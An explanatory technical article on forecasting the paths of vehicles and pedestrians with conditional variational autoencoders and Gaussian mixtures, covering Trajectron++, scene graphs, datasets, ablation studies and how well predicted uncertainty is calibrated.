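# Forecasting the paths of surrounding vehicles with conditional variational autoencoders and Gaussian mixtures, and how well the predicted uncertainty is calibrated

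## The forecasting task and why it needs a distribution

Trajectory forecasting uses the path a road user has taken so far to predict its path over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle has to do this for every car, cyclist and pedestrian around it, because a gap in traffic that is open now may close before the vehicle gets there.

Engineers commonly split the driving software into four stages. Perception detects objects from camera, radar and laser measurements and links each object's detections over time into a track. Prediction extends the tracks into the future. Planning picks a path for the automated vehicle (the ego vehicle) that keeps clear of the predicted paths, and control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The four stages repeat several times a second.

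*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines the prediction stage formally. Each road user has a state, typically its position and velocity. The input x contains every road user's current state and states over the last H time steps, plus a map of nearby lanes and crossings if available. The output is p(y | x), a probability density over their states y at the next T time steps. At two steps per second, a 3-second forecast has T = 6. The model can also take the ego vehicle's intended path as an input, so that a planner can compare how other road users would respond to different plans.

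Models usually take one to three seconds of past motion and predict the next three to eight. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, which has a long prediction horizon, models receive 1 second of tracks and a map, and must predict the joint positions of two interacting road users over the following 8 seconds. The tracks in such benchmarks are cleaner than those a moving car produces for itself. Salzmann and colleagues subtracted 22 to 24 cm from the errors of models that ran on a live detector and tracker, so that they could compare those models fairly with their own.

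### A car at a junction

Suppose a car nears a junction at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. The driver goes straight with probability 0.7 and turns right with probability 0.3. Four seconds later, the car is 32 m further up the road if it went straight. If it turned, it has slowed down and is in the side street, 14 m up the road and 12 m to the right.

Now take a neural network that must return one path and that learns by minimising the squared distance to the true one. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed what such a network converges to, given enough data and enough flexibility: the conditional average of the outcomes for that input. For the junction the average is

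$$0.7\,(0,\,32) + 0.3\,(12,\,14) = (3.6,\;26.6),$$

with the first number giving metres to the right and the second metres ahead. With ordinary lane widths that point is on the pavement, past the far corner of the side street. Nobody drives there. It still wins on squared error: the two real end points lie 21.6 m apart, and the expected squared error is 98 m² for the point on the pavement against 140 m² for a forecast of "straight on".

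The same thing happens with pedestrians. Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, describe two pedestrians walking towards each other, who may pass on the left or on the right. Averaging the two paths would have them collide. Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, blame the same loss function for earlier pedestrian models' tendency to learn an "average behavior".

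Returning only the most likely path avoids the pavement, but it gives the planner no warning of the turn the car makes three times in ten. If both paths are returned without probabilities, the planner cannot distinguish a likely turn from a very unlikely one. A full distribution addresses both problems, and Ivanovic and Pavone (2018) argue for it in *The Trajectron* because a planner can use the variance to make safer decisions.

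### Gaussians, mixtures and calibration

A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution defined completely by its mean and standard deviation. If the Gaussian forecast for the car going straight has a mean of 32 m and a standard deviation of 3 m along the road, the forecast probability that the car will be between 29 and 35 m is 68 per cent.

A position has two coordinates, so its uncertainty is described by a covariance matrix instead of a single standard deviation. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate (the standard deviation squared), and the off-diagonal entry, the covariance, measures how errors in the two coordinates vary together. Suppose the turning car is halfway round the bend, pointing 45 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 2 m along its path and 0.5 m across it. If it is further along than expected, it is both further ahead and further to the right. Each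 coordinate then has a variance of 2.125 m² and the covariance is 1.875 m², so the uncertainty forms a long ellipse tilted along the bend. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the ellipse at one standard deviation contains only 39 per cent of the probability, compared with 68 per cent within one standard deviation of the mean in one dimension.

No single Gaussian fits the junction. One with the right overall mean and spread would peak on the pavement, with a standard deviation of almost 9 m along the road. A Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussians, does much better:

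$$p(y \mid x) = 0.7\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_{\text{straight}},\Sigma_{\text{straight}}) + 0.3\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_{\text{right}},\Sigma_{\text{right}}).$$

Each term in the mixture represents one distinct future, called a mode, and its weight is the probability of that future. Its covariance describes smaller differences within the mode, such as whether the vehicle turns quickly or slowly.

The forecast involves two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. The split between 0.7 and 0.3 is aleatoric, because drivers who look alike in the input do different things. More recordings of the same kind would not change that, though an extra input, such as the indicator light, might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data contain ten cars at such junctions and three of them turned right, the true share of right turns could plausibly be anything from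 11 to 60 per cent. With 300 right turns among 1,000 cars, the range shrinks to between 27 and 33 per cent. A mixture like the one above expresses aleatoric uncertainty but does not represent epistemic uncertainty separately.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a right turn a probability of 0.3 on 1,000 occasions, the car should turn right on about 300 of them. Similarly, a region predicted to contain the car with 90 per cent probability should contain it nine times in ten. If it does so only 75 times in 100, the forecast is overconfident. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a model that gives every car at this junction 0.3, whatever its speed and position, can be calibrated. A model that responds to early braking and gives some cars 0.9 and others 0.05 can also be calibrated, and its more decisive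 forecasts, which statisticians call sharper, are much more useful to the planner.

### Displacement errors

Most published comparisons score something simpler, the distance between a predicted path and the true one. For predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and true positions $p_t$, the average and final displacement errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert,$$

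both in metres. A forecast of "straight on" for a car that turns right at the example junction has an FDE of 21.6 m.

A model can score well on FDE and still predict poorly at junctions, because averages over a whole dataset hide such misses. On the driving dataset nuScenes, Ivanovic and colleagues report that a rule which keeps each vehicle's present speed and heading is off by 2.73 m on average after 4 seconds, and Trajectron++ by 2.20 m. With an average of 2.73 m, few errors can be as large as 20 m, so most of these vehicles must have kept close to their original speed and heading.

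For models that return several paths, researchers report only the error of the best one. This error is called minADE or minFDE, or best-of-N when the model draws N random paths, with N often 20. A Stanford AI Lab post objects that picking the best path requires knowing the future, and that two models with very different spreads can get similar scores.

The junction shows how little the score has to do with probability. Let a model draw paths that follow one of the two real routes exactly, turning right a share q of the time. The best of N paths misses only when all N took the wrong route, so the expected minFDE is

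$$21.6\,\left[\,0.3\,(1-q)^N + 0.7\,q^N\,\right] \text{ metres}.$$

For N = 20, the score is lowest at q = 0.49, so a model that predicts a right turn half the time scores slightly better than one with the true share of 0.3, which scores 5 mm. Ivanovic and Pavone therefore added a score based on the likelihood of the true path, which depends on the probabilities.

### The datasets

Five collections of recordings recur in this research, and they differ in ways that affect any statement about probabilities.

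nuScenes, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with object positions marked twice a second and a detailed map. Salzmann and colleagues trained on it to forecast 3 seconds and tested up to 4. Its makers picked the scenes by hand for being interesting, and most of the data come from intersections, so the share of turning cars need not match that of ordinary driving. A retrospective, *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), traces how the dataset set standards that the field still uses.

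highD is a highway dataset. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, hovered a drone beside German motorways and filmed 110,000 vehicles at 25 frames per second over stretches of about 420 m, 16.5 hours in all. Forecasting work usually thins this to five steps per second; *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) has the common arrangement of 3 seconds in and 5 seconds out. The recordings contain 5,600 complete lane changes, roughly one for every twenty vehicles, so a model that always predicts "stay in lane" is right most of the time.

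*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan, by far the largest of the driving datasets here, with 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. Software rather than people labelled its tracks. The dataset comes with a closed-loop simulator, in which the ego vehicle's decisions change what happens next.

The ETH and UCY datasets contain only pedestrians, 1,536 of them in four places, with a position every 0.4 seconds. By convention, a model receives 3.2 seconds of motion and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. Researchers tested the early models of this family on these datasets, but uncertainty about pedestrians' paths is a poor guide to uncertainty about the paths of cars, which cannot move directly sideways.

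### From mixture density networks to Trajectron++

To avoid predicting the average of several possible outcomes, Bishop had the network output the parameters of a mixture instead of a single value. For a two-dimensional position and two components, it returns eight numbers: two weights, two pairs of coordinates for the means and two variances. He called this a mixture density network and showed that, with enough components, it can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired.

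The second component is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015) proposed in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* for problems where one input has many possible outputs. It adds a latent (unobserved) variable z on which the output depends. In one test, they gave the model a quarter of a handwritten digit and had it fill in the rest. An ordinary network produced one blurred digit, whereas the CVAE produced varied, crisp ones, sometimes a 3 and sometimes a 5 from the same fragment. The CVAE's negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, was 63.9, against 99.8 for the ordinary network. With three quarters of the digit visible, the scores were closer, at 21.0 and 26.0, as expected when less of the digit is left to predict.

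Schmerling, Leung and colleagues at Stanford applied the CVAE to driving in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). They recorded 1,105 encounters in a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes before the road divided, and either might go first. Their model predicted the other driver's accelerations over 1.5 seconds in response to each candidate plan for the automated car. *Generative Modeling of Multimodal Multi-Human Behavior* (2018) extended the method from two people to many and tested it on basketball players. The Trajectron then handled people entering and leaving the scene, and Trajectron++ added maps and a model of how vehicles move.

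The main alternative to them was the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, turns random noise and the observed past into a path, and a second network learns to tell generated paths from real ones. To forecast, one feeds the generator fresh noise and collects the resulting paths. Computing the probability density at a given position would require adding up the contributions of every noise value that leads there, which neither training nor forecasting does. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced GANs, lists the lack of an explicit density as one of their main disadvantages. But a GAN can represent very sharp distributions and doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian.

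Samples can approximate a density, but capturing rare futures takes many of them. A thousand samples estimate the 0.3 probability at the junction to within about three percentage points, but a future with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing among twenty samples. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same output regardless of the input noise. Gupta and colleagues encountered this when predicting pedestrians' paths, and added a training term that counts only the best of k sampled paths. With k = 20, the best-of-20 calculation applies to this term, so the term pulls the share of right turns at the junction towards one half. The adversarial part of the training pulls the share towards its real frequency, and nothing guarantees where it will settle.

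A CVAE with a discrete latent variable has no such gap. Trajectron++ gives z 25 possible values and attaches one Gaussian to each, so

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

is a Gaussian mixture with 25 terms, and a computer can evaluate it directly. Whether the density is right is a separate matter. Salzmann and colleagues call their model's probabilities "well-calibrated" in the caption to a single plotted scene, and none of the four error metrics they list compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

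## Encoding the scene as a graph of interacting vehicles

Trajectron++ computes its 25 Gaussians and their weights from a single vector, $e_x$, which summarises the scene around one road user. The later stages have no other information about the surrounding traffic, so a pedestrian who does not affect $e_x$ cannot shift the forecast or change its spread.

### Nodes and edges

Salzmann and colleagues represent the scene as a graph that changes as the traffic moves. Every road user is a node and has a class, such as car, bus or pedestrian. An edge runs from road user i to road user j if i may influence j. Nobody can measure influence directly, so the model uses distance instead:

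$$i \to j \quad \text{if} \quad \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \le d_{S_j},$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two positions and $d_{S_j}$ is the perception range of j's class.

The range depends on who is being influenced, so the edges need a direction. Suppose the range is 50 m for cars and 10 m for pedestrians, and a pedestrian stands 30 m in front of a car. There is an edge from the pedestrian to the car but none back, which fits how drivers look much further ahead than people on foot. The undirected graph of the earlier Trajectron had to include both influences or neither. Between two cars, the rule is still symmetric, so the car in front and the car behind get the same edges, although drivers mostly react to the one in front.

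A fixed distance threshold takes little compute, but it does not account for speed, heading or road layout. With a 50 m range, a car 60 m behind and closing at 15 metres per second is left out of the graph at first, although it will arrive in 4 seconds. When it comes within range, its whole state enters at once, which can make the forecast jump. A parked car 10 m away is included at full weight the whole time, even if it is behind a wall.

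Distance is an informative but imprecise proxy for influence. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five people watched each of a set of Waymo recordings and marked every road user who affected the recording car's driver. They marked only 13 per cent of road users. Those were 28.4 m away on average, compared with 49.4 m for all road users. A circle wide enough to include the distant road users who affect the driver will therefore also include many who do not.

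### From tracks to numbers

Trajectron++ summarises a road user's present and past states with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. This recurrent network processes the states one step at a time and carries a vector of 32 intermediate results, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The encoder treats the tracked positions as exact, although a tracker could also supply their uncertainty. When a new measurement arrives, the network only has to process the newest step, which helps keep the average forecasting time below 1.2 seconds on a laptop.

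Neighbours are harder to encode because their number changes, while a network needs an input of fixed size. Trajectron++ adds up the states of all neighbours of one class, element by element, and passes the sum to an LSTM with 8 hidden units. All edges of the same type, such as pedestrian to bus, share the same weights.

Salzmann and colleagues chose a sum over an average because it keeps information about how many neighbours there are. Five cars at 8 m/s have the same average speed as one car at that speed, but their speeds add up to 40 m/s. But the sum does not determine the number of cars. Three cars 10 m ahead, each moving at 8 m/s, give the same totals as one car 30 m ahead at 24 m/s. If positions are relative to the modelled car, one neighbour 10 m ahead and another 10 m behind have positions that add up to zero. The addition comes before the network, so no later layer can separate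 such cases.

This leaves one 8-number vector $r_k$ for each edge type k. An attention module combines them into a weighted average,

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k r_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},$$

in which a small learned network computes the scores $s_k$. For a car near a crossing, the weight on pedestrians can rise. It rises for all of them together, since the person stepping off the kerb and the person walking away are already part of the same sum.

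### The map, the ego plan and the final vector

Trajectron++ takes the map as a stack of images, one for each kind of area, such as drivable road, walkway or crossing. nuScenes supplies 11 of these images. The model cuts out the area around the road user, rotates it to match the road user's heading and passes it through a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image. The network has four layers, with filters 5, 5, 5 and 3 cells wide. The filters in the first two layers move two cells at a time, so each of these layers halves the resolution. A final dense layer reduces the result to 32 numbers.

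In a pedestrian scene from the ETH data, adding the map cut the share of sampled paths that ran into obstacles from 4.6 to 1.0 per cent, and from 21.5 to 4.9 per cent among pedestrians close to an obstacle. For vehicles on nuScenes, Salzmann and colleagues report that the map left accuracy about the same but reduced the number of paths that crossed the road boundary. A map can therefore lower the probability assigned to off-road areas even when it barely changes the most likely path.

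The last input is optional. If a planner supplies a candidate path for the ego vehicle, another LSTM with 32 hidden units processes its future steps both forwards and backwards. The encoder then joins all the parts end to end:

$$e_x = [\,\text{history};\ \text{neighbours};\ \text{map};\ \text{ego plan}\,].$$

The first three parts have 32, 8 and 32 numbers, so the encoding of all the surrounding traffic is a quarter the size of the encoding of the road user's own past. Other inputs, such as camera images or a pedestrian's gaze direction, could be added in the same way. The model conditions every later step on the vector, from the probabilities of the latent variable to the Gaussians.

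### Later graph encoders

Later designs replace the threshold, the sum or the map image. Graph attention replaces the sum with one that weights each neighbour separately, so a person stepping off the kerb can receive more weight than one walking away.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Based Interaction-Aware Multimodal 2D Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Diffusion Graph Convolutional Networks*, replace the threshold for motorway traffic. Their edge weights draw on whether two vehicles are adjacent, how far apart they are, and how dangerous their relative motion is. The distance weight fades smoothly, as $\exp(-(d/\sigma)^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances between all pairs. The risk weight grows with

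$$F_{ij} = \frac{m_i\, v_i\,(v_i - v_j)}{2\,\ell_{ij}}$$

when vehicle i is faster than vehicle j, and is zero otherwise. Here m is mass, v is speed and ℓ is the distance between the two vehicles along the road; a matching term covers sideways motion. A 1,500 kg car at 30 metres per second, 50 m behind a car that is 10 metres per second slower, gives 4,500 newtons. A car only 20 m behind at equal speed gives nothing, however high its distance weight. As written, the formula does not check which vehicle is in front, so a faster car that has already passed and is pulling away gets the same risk weight as one closing in.

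The diffusion graph convolution passes the vehicles' features along these weighted edges several times, so information about a car two places ahead can arrive through the car in between. Wu and colleagues also have the encoder estimate the neighbours' future states, because two cars that hardly affect each other now may affect each other more in three seconds.

Some models replace the map image with a lane graph. Deo, Wolff and Beijbom (2021), in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals*, cut lane centrelines into pieces of up to 20 m and make each piece a node. One type of edge leads to the next piece of the same lane, and another connects neighbouring lanes that run in a similar direction, so every path through the graph is a legal route. The model links road users to the lane pieces near them. A car in a side street therefore affects forecasts of a right turn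 more than forecasts of going straight, a distinction that is lost when neighbours are chosen only by their distance from the vehicle. *GC-GAT* (Gulzar, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2025) keeps the lane pieces but scores each one as a possible destination instead of following a route step by step. It uses attention to relate the destinations to lanes and neighbours.

On nuScenes, the best of five paths predicted by Deo and colleagues' model was off by an average of 1.30 m over 6 seconds, compared with 1.88 m for Trajectron++. 3 per cent of its predictions left the road, compared with 25 per cent for Trajectron++. Only part of this gain comes from the encoder, because combining the lane graph with a standard decoder gave an error of 1.59 m, with 8 per cent of predictions leaving the road. These scores don't depend on the probabilities assigned to the paths, so they are not evidence that a lane graph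 makes the predicted uncertainty more accurate.

### Whether forecasts depend on the neighbours

An encoder can include neighbours without the forecast depending on them. One way to find out is to take the neighbours away.

The evidence on pedestrians fairly consistently suggests that information about neighbours does not improve predictions. In *Soft Attention*, Boucaud, Aloise and Saunier (2021) rebuilt three models that use attention over neighbours. They trained each model twice on the ETH and UCY data, once with the real neighbours and once with random noise in their place. Noise did not increase the average error, which went from 0.69 to 0.65 m, from 0.66 to 0.63 m and from 0.63 to 0.62 m. In a second experiment, they gave each model two learnable switches, one for the neighbours and one for the pedestrian's own past, with a small penalty for leaving a switch on. Training always turned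 off the neighbour switch and never the other. Because the penalty favours turning switches off, the errors afterwards are better evidence. They fell slightly, to between 0.59 and 0.62 m. Assuming constant velocity gave an error of 0.56 m. The researchers trained the models to return single paths, so these results do not cover predicted spread.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) cut the edges to neighbours in a trained Trajectron++ model and compared its scores with and without them. The scores included the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the spread of the predictions. The final errors below are for the best of several predicted paths, in each dataset's own units.

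| Dataset | Road users | Final error, with / without neighbours | NLL, with / without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | Pedestrians | 0.51 / 0.52 | −0.33 / −0.33 |
| Stanford Drone | Mixed | 2.05 / 2.07 | 1.76 / 1.75 |
| nuScenes | Vehicles and pedestrians | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| SportVU | Basketball players | 5.31 / 8.98 | 5.99 / 6.77 |

The same architecture clearly uses neighbours on the basketball data, so it can learn interactions, but removing them makes almost no difference on the traffic and pedestrian data. Makansi and colleagues also built a version with a separate edge for each neighbour and a deeper network for encoding past motion. This version improved the negative log-likelihood on nuScenes from 0.52 to −1.28, but it still reached −1.26 with all neighbours removed, so the gain more likely came from the deeper network than from the separate edges.

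The nuScenes row mixes vehicles with pedestrians, so it does not show whether modeling interactions improves predictions for vehicles alone. Deo and colleagues tested only vehicles, retraining their model with and without attention to other road users. Adding this attention reduced the error of the best of five paths from 1.33 to 1.30 m.

Roelofs and colleagues found that predictions depended more on other road users, including on some that should not matter. They tested three vehicle models of other designs, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, by deleting every road user that none of the five labellers had marked. The recording car's true path should not depend on these road users. The average error of MultiPath++ barely changed, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because increases in some scenes were largely offset by decreases in others. The average size of the change in a scene, in either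 direction, was 0.141 m. Across the three models, this average was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, and in a few scenes the change reached several metres. In one of these scenes, the predictions no longer included the correct right turn.

Deleting the relevant road users changed the errors by 0.145 m on average across the models, while deleting the irrelevant ones changed them by 0.131 m. There are far more irrelevant road users, however, and deleting an equal number of them changed the errors by only 0.051 m, so the models respond about three times as strongly to a relevant road user as to an irrelevant one. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models also use other cars to infer where the road is, because some forecasts violated the road layout once those cars were deleted. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the error of one MultiPath++ version from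 0.900 to 0.819 m and its sensitivity to irrelevant road users from 0.226 to 0.183 m.

A second measure from Makansi and colleagues makes it less likely that changes that cancel out also explain the flat nuScenes result for Trajectron++. In each scene they took only the neighbour that improved the forecast most, and even its contribution was close to zero on average. A random road user added to the scene contributed about as much.

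### What an ignored neighbour does to the spread

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 8 metres per second, and in one such scene in ten a pedestrian steps out. With a pedestrian, the car stops after 12 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Without one it travels 24 m in the next 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 m. A model that ignores the pedestrian has to give the same forecast in both cases, and the best it can do is mix them. The variance of the mixture is

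$$0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.9 \times 2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (24 - 12)^2 = 16.7 \text{ m}^2,$$

a standard deviation of 4.1 m. The forecast is therefore about twice as wide as it should be on an empty crossing. When a pedestrian does step out, it still gives the stop a probability of only 0.1.

This forecast is calibrated over all scenes, since the car does stop one time in ten. But it underestimates the chance that the car drives on when the crossing is empty, and badly overestimates it when the crossing is occupied. A calibration check that pools all scenes cannot detect these errors.

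Ignoring the pedestrian also has little effect on the average likelihood when pedestrians are rare. It raises the negative log-likelihood by an average of 0.33 if one scene in ten has a pedestrian, 0.06 if one in a hundred does, and 0.008 if one in a thousand does. The last increase is about as large as the difference in the Stanford Drone row, which is in the opposite direction. The car's past motion also provides some of the same information as the pedestrian, because a driver who has noticed the pedestrian may already be braking. The near-zero differences on nuScenes could therefore mean that the model ignores neighbours or that neighbours rarely add information to the car's past motion. The distinction matters for a planner because a wrong forecast is most dangerous in the rare scenes where neighbours do add information.

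### Conditioning on the ego vehicle's plan

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that a forecast made without the ego vehicle's plan has to average over everything the ego vehicle might do. This makes the forecast awkward to use for planning. Including the plan as an input removes this part of the spread. It also gives a way to measure interaction, since another driver whose forecast shifts a lot when the plan changes is probably interacting with the ego vehicle.

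Salzmann and colleagues report that adding the ego vehicle's plan to Trajectron++ substantially reduced errors and road-boundary violations in its predictions for the other vehicles on nuScenes. However, the negative log-likelihood one second ahead worsened from −4.26 to −3.90, and three seconds ahead it barely changed, from −1.76 to −1.75.

Lower errors on recorded data do not show that the model predicts how other vehicles would react to the ego vehicle. The model learns $p(y \mid x, y_R)$, which describes what other vehicles did in recordings where the ego vehicle drove path $y_R$, but planning requires $p(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(y_R))$, which describes what they would do if the ego vehicle were made to drive that path.

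Say another driver gives way in 30 per cent of encounters at a junction, whatever the ego vehicle does. The human who drove the recording car could tell from a wave of the hand, which the tracks do not include. That human entered the junction in 95 per cent of the encounters where the other driver gave way, and in 5 per cent of the rest. In the recordings, the probability that the other driver gives way when the ego vehicle enters is

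$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = 0.89.$$

A planner that relies on this number will treat entering as a way to make others yield, when seven in ten drivers would actually keep coming. Real drivers do react to each other, so the true gap is probably smaller, but the recordings alone are not enough to measure it.

Feeding in the full path has a second problem. Over three seconds, the ego vehicle's recorded path already includes its reactions to other vehicles. If it braked in the third second because a car cut in during the second, the model can use the braking to predict the cut-in. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this, and a planner cannot reproduce it, because its candidate plans are not reactions to events that have yet to happen.

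*Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026), which is not about driving, gives conditions under which the two probabilities are equal. No unobserved factor may influence both the choice of action and what follows, and every action considered must have some chance of occurring in every situation in the data. The wave of the hand violates the first condition. Driving data also violate the second, because careful drivers almost never pull out into a one-second gap, so the network can only extrapolate when given such a plan. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point with a left turn at a junction, where waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what other road users do. Each recording contains only the option the driver took, so a test on recordings cannot score the forecasts for the other two.

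## The latent variable that separates possible manoeuvres

Trajectron++ turns the scene vector $e_x$ into a mixture with one term for each of the 25 values of the latent variable z:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p_\psi(y \mid x, z)\, p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The subscripts θ and ψ stand for the weights of the prior network and the decoder. The prior network uses $e_x$ to compute a score for each value of z, and a softmax converts the scores into the probabilities $p_\theta(z \mid x)$. The decoder takes $e_x$ and one value of z and returns a density over future paths, built from one Gaussian per time step. At the example junction, one value of z could stand for going straight, with a probability of about 0.7, and another for turning right, with about 0.3, while the other 23 values would have probabilities near zero.

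The recordings contain the paths that cars took but no labels for z. During training, a third network therefore estimates the probability of each value of z, $q_\phi(z \mid x, y)$. It is an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads the road user's true future path forwards and backwards. That path is unknown on the road, so the model uses only the prior network's probabilities for z when forecasting.

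### The evidence lower bound

Training should raise the log-likelihood, $\log p(y \mid x)$, of the recorded paths. In their tutorial, Ivanovic and colleagues multiply and divide each term of the sum by q, which turns it into an average over q:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z q(z \mid x, y)\, \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}.$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

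$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term measures how well the decoder predicts the true path when z is drawn from q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_z q \log (q/p)$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. It penalises q for using information about the future that the prior network does not receive.

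The bound is lower than the log-likelihood by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x,y))$. The posterior $p(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability of each value of z once the path is known, and it follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose the car at the junction turns right, and the decoder gives its path a density of 0.01 under "straight" and 0.5 under "right".

| Value of z | Prior | Density of the true path | Prior × density | Posterior |
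|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.955 |

The likelihood is 0.007 + 0.150 = 0.157, and its logarithm is −1.85. If q equals the posterior, the first term of the bound is −0.87 and the KL divergence is 0.98, so the bound is also −1.85. If q ignores the path and repeats the prior, the KL divergence is zero, but the first term becomes

$$0.7 \log 0.01 + 0.3 \log 0.5 = -3.43.$$

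The forecast is the same in both cases. Only q has changed, and a poor q makes the model look worse than it is.

### Why use a bound at all

Variational autoencoders need the evidence lower bound when z is continuous, because the sum over z is then an integral that a computer usually cannot evaluate exactly. When z has only 25 values, a computer can evaluate the sum exactly. Ivanovic and colleagues note that this is tractable for a small latent space, and Trajectron++ already runs the decoder for all 25 values during training.

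In *Multiple Futures Prediction*, Tang and Salakhutdinov (2019) compute the posterior exactly from the current weights, as in the table, so they don't need a separate network for q. They can do this because their vehicle model has fewer than ten values of z. They then adjust the weights to raise the bound. These two steps are a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The bound equals the log-likelihood each time they recompute the posterior, so both have the same gradient at that point. *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction* (2021) and *LatentFormer* (2022) also use the exact posterior.

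For Trajectron++ the bound is therefore a design choice. One thing it offers is separate terms that the designer can weight, and Salzmann and colleagues make use of this. Their objective, for N training examples, is

$$\max_{\phi,\theta,\psi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\psi(y_i \mid x_i, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x_i, y_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x_i)\big) + \alpha\, I_q(x; z).$$

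Training sums the first term over all 25 values of z instead of drawing samples. The weight β starts low and rises along an S-shaped curve. A low β early in training lets q encode as much information as possible in z, and the later increase shifts this encoding from q to the prior network. The final β depends on the size of $e_x$ and is higher when the model uses a map. The weight α stays at 1.

The last term, the mutual information between x and z, measures how much the scene reveals about z. Salzmann and colleagues adapted it from Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*. They use the prior network's output in place of q and average over a batch of scenes, which makes the term

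$$I \approx H\big(\overline{p(z \mid x)}\big) - \overline{H\big(p(z \mid x)\big)},$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and the bars are averages over the batch. The term is large when the scenes between them use many values of z while each single scene concentrates on a few.

### What the objective does to the mode probabilities

In the plain bound, with β = 1 and α = 0, the best prior probabilities for a given kind of scene are the average of q over the paths that cars took there. An inaccurate q can distort both the weight of a mode and its width. If three in ten cars turn right and q assigns every car to the correct mode, the prior network learns a probability of 0.3 for "right". If q assigns only 80 per cent of each turning car to "right" and the rest to "straight", it learns 0.24. About 8 per cent of the weight in the "straight" mode then comes from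 cars that turned. To cover them, its Gaussian needs an extra standard deviation of almost 6 m along the line between the two end points.

Training pushes q towards the posterior, since that tightens the bound, but Zhao and colleagues show that a good bound does not guarantee an accurate q. In their simplest example, the data are two numbers, −1 and 1, and z is continuous. The bound can grow without limit while q moves infinitely far from the posterior. This example requires an unbounded z, so it does not apply to a z with 25 fixed values. They also found inaccurate inference on real datasets, which they attribute partly to the training objective, because it tends to favour fitting the data over accurate inference when the network cannot do both.

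The weight β changes the target itself. For a given β, the best q is proportional to

$$p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A β above 1 shrinks the differences between densities. In the example, the turning car's weight on "right" is 0.955 at β = 1, 0.75 at β = 2 and 0.48 at β = 5. If three in ten cars turn, and every path has a density of 0.5 under its own mode and 0.01 under the other, the probability of a right turn that maximises the objective is 0.29 at β = 1, 0.23 at β = 2 and zero at β = 5, where the rarer mode disappears. These values assume a fixed decoder and the best possible q.

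A complete path consists of several positions, so its density under the wrong manoeuvre is usually much less than a fiftieth of its density under the right one. This largely protects a clear turn, but it gives less protection to modes that overlap, such as gentle and firm braking.

The mutual-information term has the opposite effect and favours confident probabilities. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of junction, one where cars split 0.7 to 0.3 between two values of z and one where the split is reversed. Suppose also that q identifies every path correctly. With α = β = 1, the objective is highest when the prior network outputs 0.90 and 0.10. With β = 10, it is highest at 0.72 and 0.28, close to the true split. A large β therefore limits this overconfidence, but it also merges modes that overlap.

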